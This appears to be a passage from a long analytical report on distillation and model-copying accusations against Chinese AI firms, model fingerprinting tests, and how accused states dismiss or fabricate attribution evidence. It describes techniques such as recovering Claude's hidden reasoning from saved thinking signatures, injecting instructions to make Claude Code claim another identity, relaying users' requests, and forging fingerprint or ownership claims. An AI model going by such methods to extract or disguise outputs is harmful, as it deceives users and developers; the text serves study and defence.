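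Seventeen days is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Kratsios did not need to claim that Moonshot did this, because the company could have finished most of K3's training before June and then fine-tuned it on Fable's answers. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shows how soon a company can start collecting answers from a new model, and a few hundred thousand could be enough for a round of fine-tuning. Xian's point makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but it does not rule out a late contribution.

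### The joint advisory of 8 September

In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge with more detail, writing that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They said Moonshot's wider campaign had been running since at least mid-2025 but did not say when it had collected the Fable data, so they did not answer Xian directly. They also listed five older Claude models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, among Moonshot's sources. If that is right, Moonshot could have been training on Claude's answers long before Fable existed, and the 15 days matter only to the claim about Fable.

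According to the advisory, DeepSeek's targets included legal tasks, creative writing and "agentic functions", in which a model uses tools and carries out several steps by itself. It also describes how MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identify itself as a MiniMax product. This might have kept the name "Claude", one of the more obvious signs of distillation, out of the training data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, adds that Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year.

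In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies do not explain how they know any of this or mention any test on a Chinese model. The descriptions of proxy services and shared subscriptions could easily have come from the developers' account records. Other details, such as the companies' systems for checking whether a developer had tampered with its answers, would be harder to see from outside the companies and may come from intelligence.

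Moonshot's list names one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under a permissive licence, so Moonshot would not have needed a fake account to use it.

### Dates that do not fit

In their entry on DeepSeek, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the company distilled 12 listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but several of those models were released after mid-2025.

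| Model on the list | Public release | Next DeepSeek R1 or V3 release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano) | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
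| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 fall outside the stated period, and Grok 4 is borderline. DeepSeek kept using the name V3 for later versions, which could explain why the agencies connected these models with V3. Answers from Sonnet 4.5, for example, could have gone into V3.2. But the later versions do not explain the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic and its testers could have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The agencies most likely combined evidence from a longer period and gave the wrong end date.

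The list also provides little support for the idea that distillation explains R1's original success. When R1 appeared in January 2025, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were probably the only listed models that anyone could have used. The original V3 came out even earlier. The agencies call its advertised training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are right that the figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek itself had written that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

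The wrong date suggests that nobody checked the dates on the list before three agencies endorsed it, and a defence lawyer would emphasise that. The accusation could still be true despite the error.

### Beijing's answers

China's government answered in general terms, without pointing out the dates. A day after the advisory, the commerce ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

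Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that she did not address any allegations about particular companies, and that the companies had apparently not rebutted them either.

China's commerce ministry is right that distillation is normal, and American officials agree. Kratsios had praised "legitimate AI distillation" in the post in which he accused Moonshot. The dispute is about fake accounts, stolen credentials and evasion of access controls, which the ministry did not explain in its answer.

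### Anthropic's September report

The most detailed evidence came that month from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Five of them are also in the advisory, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. StepFun, the sixth company in the advisory, does not appear in the report. The daily averages below are calculated from the volumes the report gives for five campaigns.

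| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

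The companies did not use every exchange as training data. Zhipu used Claude partly to grade answers and clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used it for research on new model designs. The totals are therefore a better measure of how heavily the companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it.

Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning from customers and returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets its own system look up the reasoning later. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. This goes well beyond asking a model questions and keeping the answers, and it strengthens the developers' argument that the companies took something secret, which matters for trade-secret law.

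One finding is that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out users of certain programming tools, including Claude Code, and relayed some of their requests. Anthropic could therefore see material that people had meant for Chinese models, including surveillance footage from Chengdu submitted to Moonshot's Kimi by a user probably linked to the Chinese army.

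These requests are good evidence of where the traffic came from, because their contents could not easily have come from ordinary Claude customers. Attributing traffic by account alone would be less reliable, because some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

In some cases, the companies used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime had it write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. This may have let Anthropic see both that a company collected answers and how it used them. But as in February, Anthropic asked readers to trust its account of the records.

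Anthropic's report fits poorly with the government's charge about Fable. Anthropic wrote that only one of the cases it described involved Fable or the related Mythos models. In that case, according to the report, Zhipu sought Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

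This does not disprove the government's claim, because Anthropic presented a selection of cases and the agencies may have had intelligence that Anthropic could not publish. But Anthropic was better placed than anyone to notice Moonshot collecting "significant" amounts of Fable's output. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 remains weak, although Anthropic's account, if accurate, is strong evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude.

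### What a test of Kimi K3 could establish

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, five days after Kratsios's accusation (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model and examine it. Weight fingerprints are the most reliable tests available, but they test whether weights were copied, and the accusation is of distillation.

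If Anthropic compared K3's weights with Claude's and found no match, the result would neither support Kratsios nor clear Moonshot. It would still help keep the public debate accurate, because Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had called the alleged distillation a "heist". A match would point to stolen weights, which would be far more serious than the present accusation.

Behavioural tests are more relevant, provided that examiners run the published weights themselves. If they had tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services, those services might have relayed some requests to Claude, and a close match would have shown nothing about the Chinese model. Users who saw "Kimi" call itself Claude may also have been talking to Claude. If K3 calls itself Claude when it runs on an independent computer, relaying cannot be the reason, though stray web text in its training data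 still could be.

To test the claim about Fable, examiners would need questions that Fable and the Opus models answer in characteristically different ways, so that they could see which Claude model K3 resembles more. Questions that produce mistakes would work best, as in the Stemma test. Models published before 9 June, including Moonshot's own Kimi K2.7, would be good controls because their developers could hardly have trained them on Fable. If K3 shared Fable's peculiarities much more often than the controls did, the government's claim would become considerably more plausible.

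Such a result would still not show whether Moonshot had collected the answers itself or bought them, as SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Account records are better evidence of who collected the answers, while a behavioural test could help show that those answers were used to train the finished model.

A planted mark could connect suspicious accounts to a student model more directly. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A developer could also use these alterations to identify a student model by giving each suspicious group of accounts its own invented answers to obscure questions. If K3's published weights reproduced the answers given to one group, anyone could repeat the test, and Moonshot would have to explain how its model had learned them. As of early December, no accuser appears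 to have published such a result.

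## How accused states dismiss probabilistic evidence

A government or company accused of copying a model can reply that its accuser has published no evidence, that the statistics do not prove copying, or that the similarity has an innocent cause. Any of these replies can be correct. An outsider can test the first by asking what evidence others can check, and the second by asking how often unrelated models look just as similar. An accused party that claims an innocent cause should provide the records that would exist if the claim were true.

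Officials often reject a charge while defending the practice, as China's commerce ministry did in response to the American distillation charges. In the Chinese state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the American agencies had "provided no evidence". Publishing account records would answer that complaint, but it would not settle whether distillation is wrong.

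The best-documented dispute over a weight fingerprint involved two Chinese companies, and no government made the accusation.

### Huawei's Pangu model and the score of 0.927

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The group's paper lists six names but no institution. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that the person behind it claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

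The accusation was that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, not that it had stolen the weights. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone build on it if they keep the required notices. If the allegation was true, Huawei had failed to give credit and had misdescribed how it made its own model.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple way to compare two language models. Each layer of a model contains four grids of weights, called attention matrices, that control how the model relates words to one another. The examiner calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each grid, which gives four curves per model showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The examiner then rescales the curves and calculates how closely each one correlates with the same curve in the other model.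 For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

HonestAGI reported that most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. But of the 13 models it listed besides Pangu, nine were Qwen models, three were Llama models or derived from them, and one was OLMoE, an American research model. Three families are too few to show how often unrelated models resemble each other by chance.

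The group also compared models known to be related, including one that Alibaba had made by "upcycling", which expands a small model into a larger one with several parallel sub-networks. The curves stayed similar, so the method can probably detect the kind of copying the group alleged. But these comparisons don't show how often it would wrongly flag unrelated models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

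HonestAGI also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. Developers often reuse the program that runs a model while training their own weights, so the notice is weak evidence about where the weights came from.

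### Whether the critics were right about the score

Critics objected that unrelated models with similar numbers of layers could also score highly on HonestAGI's measure. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later found support for this objection in *Who Built This Model?*. They applied the measure to 27 pairs of models from different developers, and five pairs scored at least as high as Pangu and Qwen.

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
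|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | Unrelated | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 0.952 |
| Yi 6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | Unrelated | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 0.928 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | Disputed | 0.927 |

If 5 in 27 unrelated pairs score this high, the likelihood ratio of such a score is at most about 5, even if every derived model reaches it. Someone who had put the chance that Huawei copied Qwen at 10 per cent should have raised it to about 38 per cent. This is a good reason to investigate, but not to announce that Huawei copied Qwen.

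The figure of 5 in 27 is rough, because the pairs come from only eight models, and all five high scores involve Mistral 7B or DeepSeek LLM 7B. Chen and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, but they used public models, so anyone who doubts the scores can recalculate them.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, conclude from the Pangu dispute that a score without context convinces nobody. Their tool combines HonestAGI's measure with three others and prints the scores of unrelated models beside each result. Because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, it reports a match only at an estimated probability of 90 per cent or more, and even then describes the weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation". In a test on 15 real models, 13 had a parent among the candidates, and the tool identified it correctly every time. It made no false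 match in 107 other comparisons, but even if those were all independent, the false positive rate could be nearly 3 per cent.

### A better test of the same models

Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations in the Pangu dispute. But both companies had published their weights, and by August 2025 a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing had compared them using a different and much stronger test.

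*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in a model. In Qwen2.5-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers. Zhang took the 101,486 tokens the two models share and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If the models are unrelated, this rotation should thoroughly mix the 5,120 positions. If one model started from the other's weights, each position should still correspond mainly to a single position in the other model.

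The test scores how close the rotation comes to a one-to-one matching of positions, with a maximum of 5,120. The p-value is roughly

p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2)

where c is the score and n is the number of positions. The factor n! is the number of possible matchings, and corrects for the fact that the test picks the best one. By this formula, a score below about 280 is no evidence of a relationship. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, for a p-value of about 10 to the power of −3,222,373.

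A number like that invites disbelief, and Zhang warns that the true p-value is much larger because rounding errors might even halve the score. Halving it would still give a p-value of about 10 to the power of −793,000. The more important question is whether a random rotation fairly models two separately trained networks. Zhang's controls suggest that it does. Three pairs of unrelated models showed no significant match. Zhang also trained four small models from two random starting points and two datasets, and the test matched those that shared a starting point but not those that shared only their data.

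This is strong evidence that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B are related. The test cannot show which came first, but Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B, so Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. A shared ancestor could also produce a match, but Huawei does not appear to have named one, or to have published training logs or early checkpoints like those Upstage showed its critics.

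HonestAGI was probably right that Huawei had used Qwen, but its critics were right that the 0.927 correlation was weak evidence for it. An accused state could exploit a case like this by refuting the weakest published test and ignoring a stronger one. Accusers can make that harder by publishing their best test first, along with its results for unrelated models.

No court or independent panel ruled on the dispute, and Huawei does not seem to have withdrawn its denial. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu alleged online that a team at Huawei had repackaged other companies' models, but nobody appears to have verified this publicly.

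### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In late May 2024, three student developers in the United States released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said they had trained it for under $500. Users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua and the Chinese company ModelBest had published shortly before. The developers first replied that they had borrowed only its tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. The dispute ended within days with an apology.

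The Chinese team then tested Llama3-V on a rare skill, reading characters from a collection of bamboo slips more than 2,000 years old. The team had scanned and labelled the characters and trained its own model to read them, but had not published the data. Llama3-V could also read them, and it made many of the same mistakes. In early June two of Llama3-V's developers apologised and withdrew it.

The bamboo slips were persuasive evidence because an independently developed model had almost no chance of learning to read them. Few people had the images, and fewer still had the labels needed to learn from them. Nobody calculated the likelihood ratio, but it must have been enormous. By contrast, a correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence because correlations that high are fairly common among unrelated models.

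The test was also easy to understand. A reader didn't need to know what an attention matrix is or trust someone's choice of threshold to see that a small project in the United States was unlikely to have labelled ancient Chinese characters from an unpublished collection. The shared mistakes strengthened the case, as they do in the Stemma test.

Distillation could also have passed on the skill, but the similar structure and code made copying more likely. Investigators could compare the published weights directly.

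The two cases also differed in who was accused. The Llama3-V developers were students with little to gain from a long fight. Huawei was presenting Pangu as proof that its chips could train a leading model, so an admission would have harmed it much more. Even evidence as striking as the bamboo slips might not have produced an apology from Huawei, and such evidence would be even less likely to produce one from a government.

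### North Korea and the attack on Sony

In the Sony case, the accuser published little evidence at first and much more later. On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace began leaking files from Sony Pictures after wiping many of the company's computers. They later threatened cinemas over *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

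The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December. It cited similarities to malicious software that North Korean hackers had used before, contacts between the new software and internet addresses linked to North Korea, and a resemblance to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. It said it could not share all its information because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods.

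Many security experts were unconvinced. Bruce Schneier called the evidence tenuous. Others argued that hackers copy one another's code, that anyone could have routed an attack through the listed addresses, and that a disgruntled former employee might be responsible. These were reasonable objections to the published evidence, but the critics had not seen the unpublished evidence.

North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation. Such an offer carries little risk for an accused state that expects a refusal, and the refusal makes the accuser look secretive. A Chinese company accused of stealing Claude's weights could similarly ask Anthropic to hand them over for an independent comparison.

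American officials then released a little more evidence. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, revealing IP addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that month *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years before the attack. The report helped explain the government's confidence, but North Korea also learned from it that its networks were not secure.

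The Justice Department gave a much fuller account in September 2018, when it unsealed a criminal complaint of about 180 pages against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Investigators had obtained roughly 100 search warrants for about 1,000 email and social media accounts. They used shared devices and North Korean internet addresses to trace accounts involved in the Sony attack to accounts Park had used while working for a North Korean front company in China. The complaint also linked the attack to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to the WannaCry attack.

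The complaint answered the main objections much better than the 2014 statement had. Shared code could have come from an unrelated hacker, but it was much harder to explain away the same people's accounts, devices and software appearing in several operations. Security companies could also compare the details with their own records.

The case did not persuade North Korea, which said that Park did not exist and called it a smear. By then almost four years had passed since the attack. The United States had imposed sanctions in January 2015, while experts were still arguing about the evidence. A government accusing another of model theft could face the same choice between acting early on evidence it cannot show and waiting until it can publish a case.

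### The argument over publishing evidence

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the American legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argues that international law should require governments to support public attributions with enough evidence for outside experts to check them against their own information. She doesn't propose a fixed probability that the evidence must meet.

This would make false accusations riskier and true ones harder to dismiss. Eichensehr also argues that international rules cannot develop without reliable public accounts of what states do online. Her standard would apply only to public accusations, so a government that could not reveal its evidence could still complain privately.

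The usual objection is that publishing evidence can destroy its source. Publishing an intercepted message may reveal which telephone is insecure, and publishing an informant's report may identify the informant. If the accused state then cuts off the source, the accuser may miss the next theft. A strict rule could also help careful thieves, because a government might know who was responsible from a single secret source but have to stay silent in public.

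Eichensehr's side of the argument is stronger for fingerprints when the suspect model is public, because a government can describe a comparison of weights without endangering a spy.

A government can publish evidence that one model was derived from another more easily than evidence that a state ordered the theft, which is often the hardest part of an accusation to make public. If the government published strong fingerprint evidence but kept its intercepts secret, the accused state could accept that the models match and deny any official involvement. It could blame a rogue employee or say that the company had bought the model in good faith. The accuser would then have to publish some evidence of the state's role or limit its accusation to the company.

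Governments can also show their evidence to somebody they trust without publishing it. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that states share more intelligence about rule-breaking with international organisations that can keep it secret. One of its examples is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. A similar body for AI could compare the victim's weights with the suspect's and publish only its finding, but this would not persuade Beijing's supporters unless China accepted the body's staff as neutral.

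### Does better evidence change people's minds?

Few experiments directly test the effects of publishing proof. The closest one varied how certain an attribution was, but didn't test different ways of publishing the evidence. In *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to imagined cyber attacks. People were less willing to retaliate when the attacker's identity was less certain, but they gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals.

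This suggests that an American government could win support at home for punishing China with fairly weak evidence. That is a reason for caution, since public approval would be a poor guide for officials to whether the accusation was sound. The experiment measured only Americans' support for retaliation, so it does not show how people in Brazil or Indonesia would judge a fingerprint.

Even detailed evidence can leave most people in an accused country unconvinced. In September 2018 Britain published names, photographs and travel records for two Russian officers it accused of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. In a poll the next month by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 3 per cent of Russians blamed their own intelligence services for the poisoning and 28 per cent blamed Britain's. The poll cannot show what Russians would have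 thought without the evidence, and some may have been reluctant to answer honestly. Still, published proof will probably not turn the accused state's public against its leaders.

### Who needs to be convinced

The accused government is the party least likely to admit anything, but an accusation can be useful without an admission. China made the 2015 agreement on trade secrets without ever accepting the American hacking charges of 2014. Accusers can therefore watch what a government does after an accusation, even if its public answer never changes.

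Allied officials can see secret evidence, so they have less reason to care that the public cannot. A complaint about statistics is more likely to persuade them, because their own analysts may find that a test has a high false positive rate. The accuser may then lose an ally that would otherwise have joined a statement.

Governments outside the alliance usually have only the published evidence, and some rely on Chinese technology. An accused state's reply that "you have shown us nothing" is persuasive to them. Zhang's test takes less than an hour on an ordinary computer, so a university in a neutral country could have checked the Pangu accusation independently. It couldn't check an accusation involving a secret American model unless the developer gave it access to the weights or to a planted mark.

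Customers have more practical concerns, such as price, quality and legal risk. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in which Chinese models were used more than American ones in each of the 19 weeks up to 6 September 2026. By then American officials and developers had been making accusations for months. One service does not represent the whole market, and the accusations may have slowed growth, but they had not driven developers away. A company that can show its customers a valid licence may not need to win the technical argument.

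Courts are different because a bare denial can be enough for an accused company only when the government's evidence is weak. In a criminal trial, Huawei's lawyers could have used the five unrelated pairs in Chen and colleagues' study to attack the score of 0.927. Zhang's result would have been much harder to attack, and the jury would have wanted to know where the training logs were.

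## The charge that the evidence was fabricated

An accused government can also allege that the accuser invented the evidence, as China did in 2024 in response to a major American hacking accusation. Fabrication does happen. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues to incriminate somebody else.

### China's reports on Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American critical infrastructure. They published technical details of the attacks but did not explain how they connected the group to the Chinese state.

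China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and two partners used those details to dispute the attribution to China. Their report, *Volt Typhoon* (April 2024), starts from 29 files that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had listed. The investigators found 13 of them in VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files, and linked them to five IP addresses. All five also appeared in a security company's report on Dark Power, a criminal ransomware group. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was probably a criminal gang, and that American agencies had blamed China to get more money from Congress.

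The link to Dark Power is weak. The five addresses appear in a report on that gang, but CVERC itself found that they were connected with many other attacks.

According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024), a second report in July alleged that American agencies had invented the group to help extend Section 702, a surveillance law. The third, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), called the affair a "political farce". Its main evidence was Marble, a CIA toolkit whose source code WikiLeaks published in 2017. Marble can disguise a program's code, which CVERC compares to erasing the developers' "fingerprints", and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson endorsed the reports and accused American agencies and companies of working together to "frame China".

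Marble is evidence that the CIA could plant false clues, but not that it did so here. Volt Typhoon also relied mainly on tools already on its victims' networks, which left little new code to disguise. *China's Influence Ops*, by the American security company SentinelOne, found no new evidence in the third report. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting with American officials.

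### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

Olympic Destroyer was a program that wiped computers during the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that the program's wiping component had a "Rich header" identical to one in software from the Lazarus Group, the hackers linked to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add this header automatically to record which tools the developer used. SecurityWeek reported that no other files in Kaspersky's database had the same header.

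The header described a file made with Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file. It also found a version of the program that the attackers seem to have made in a hurry about 100 minutes after the attack, with a header that appears genuine. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that Britain blamed Russia for the operation in October 2020.

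Forgery limits how much a perfect match can prove. Suppose unrelated files share the same file header by accident one time in a billion, but attackers forge one in 1 of every 1,000 attacks. The probability of a match without a real connection is then about 1 in 1,000, and the likelihood ratio is at most about 1,000 instead of a billion. A tiny p-value for a model fingerprint match likewise rules out coincidence but not fraud.

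### Why fingerprints invite the charge

Independent researchers could examine the Olympic Destroyer malware themselves, but in a dispute about a secret American model, the accuser holds the original weights, the secret mark and often the only test.

A dishonest accuser could take a Chinese company's published weights, modify them slightly and present the result as its own earlier model. A weight test would correctly find that the two models were related, but the accuser would have done the copying.

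Choosing a mark after the test would be even easier. If a suspect model answers a random string with the number 48213907, the accuser could claim that this number was the secret mark. The chance of a coincidence is one in a hundred million only if the accuser chose the number before the test. An accuser could also mislead people without inventing anything, by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Like screening many models, this makes a false match more likely.

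Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim about watermarks in Chinese models is already open to the charge of fabrication. If a developer revealed such a watermark now, without proof that it had chosen the pattern earlier, Beijing could reply that Americans had searched the Chinese models for a pattern and then called it a watermark.

### How researchers made false claims succeed

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether a dishonest accuser could claim ownership of a model that someone else had trained independently. They surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership of image-recognition models, 11 using watermarks and five using fingerprints, and attacked six. In most of these schemes, the accuser submits test images, and a judge checks whether the suspect model makes the same unusual mistakes as the accuser's. The researchers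 prepared images that many unrelated models misread in the same way. They did not need access to the suspect model and could have prepared the images before it existed.

With a moderate threshold for a match, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes. With the strictest threshold, they succeeded against five and failed against the sixth only in experiments where it required a perfect score. The researchers also made a false claim to the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. The model gave the answers they wanted on about 68 per cent of the images, above the strictest thresholds for that measure, which ranged from 2 to 59 per cent.

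The attack requires data similar to the suspect's training data, so it may fail against models trained on rare or private material. It does not apply to marks that an owner encodes directly in the weights, although thieves can easily remove those. The experiments also provide little evidence of how often false claims would succeed against language models.

Later work found similar weaknesses in other fingerprint methods. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that an accuser can make false claims with three methods that use test inputs, and proposes a more targeted kind of fingerprint as a remedy. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the *SELF* fingerprint, attacked HuRef, a method for language models that combines the weights with chosen inputs. They made two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, look closely related by changing only the inputs. *SELF* uses only the weights, so an accuser has no inputs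 to manipulate.

In August 2026, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* described ownership verification as a "critical unsolved challenge". Its method builds the test using only the owner's model, so the owner could finish the test before seeing any suspect model. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this precaution helps but is not enough.

### Matching the remedy to the charge

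| What the accused says | What the accuser needs |
|---|---|
| "You chose the mark, or made your original, after seeing our model" | A dated commitment to both |
| "You tampered with our model before testing it" | A recorded hash and source for the suspect file |
| "Your test would accuse anybody" | Comparison models chosen in advance |
| "You invented the result" | Published code that anyone can run on open weights |
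| "You did not calculate the fingerprint from your original" | A zero-knowledge proof |
| "Nobody independent has seen your evidence" | Testing by a neutral laboratory |

### Dated commitments

A developer can prove that it chose a mark early, without revealing it, by publishing a hash of it. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any text or file into a code of 64 characters. The code for "12345678" begins ef797c81, while the code for "123456789" begins 15e2b0d3. No one has a practical way to calculate the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code.

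A short mark is still easy to guess, because an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million eight-digit numbers within minutes. The developer therefore joins the mark m to a long random string r and publishes

c = SHA-256(r followed by m)

Suppose that in March a developer writes down a secret prompt, the answer 70519342, the instructions for the test and the threshold for a match. It adds a random string, hashes the whole text and publishes the resulting code in a newspaper. In September a suspect model gives the secret answer. The developer then reveals the text and the random string, and anybody can hash them and check the result against the published code. To cheat by preparing two texts with the same code, the developer would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

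The developer should publish a hash of its weights too. If that hash predates the suspect model's release, the developer cannot have made those weights from the released file. The developer should hash each mark separately, so that it can reveal one and keep the others secret.

A dishonest developer could publish many commitments and later reveal only the one that fits. If a mark consists of ten yes-or-no answers, 1,024 commitments cover every possibility. Outsiders therefore need to know how many commitments the developer made, which a public register could show.

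Liu and colleagues got false claims to succeed even though they assumed that the accuser had to make a dated commitment to a test. Such a commitment proves when the accuser chose the test, but not that the test is fair. Cheating is even easier without a commitment, and the researchers knew of no existing model whose owner had made one.

An early date also doesn't prove who trained the model. A Chinese company could reply that the American developer had stolen an unreleased version of its model first. Training records would help settle this, but they can be forged too. In a method called proof-of-learning, a developer saves intermediate versions of its model so that a judge can repeat the training between them. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which researchers forged records that passed this check for less than the cost of the training.

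Nor does a commitment prove theft, since the suspect's developer may have had a licence or got the weights from a public leak.

In a distillation case, the developer could commit to marked answers before sending them to suspicious accounts. It would also have to show that it had not put the same answers on the web, where any company might collect them. Publishing a daily hash of its account records would show that nobody had edited them later, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

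### The source of the suspect model

An accuser could download a Chinese company's model, train its own mark into the copy and announce that it had found the mark. To answer this charge, investigators should record the file's hash and where and when they downloaded it. If the company has published the weights, other people who downloaded them can check that their copies have the same hash. The company may later replace the file on its page, so before announcing anything, investigators could ask a university in another country to save a copy. They should also check that the file came from the company's official account, in case somebody else posted it in the company's name.

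A file that an intelligence agency copied from a private data centre is much harder to defend. Its hash can show that nobody has changed the file since the agency recorded the hash, but the accused government can still say the agency fabricated the whole file. Outsiders could not check that claim unless the company had signed the file cryptographically or somebody else had a copy.

Evidence from an online service is weak because a transcript of a model's answers is easy to fake, and the provider can change the model overnight, so a later test may give a different result. Several laboratories could reduce both problems by sending the same prompts at the same time from unconnected accounts. However, the service might still be imitating another model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines this risk, which it calls fingerprint spoofing.

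### Comparison models and public code

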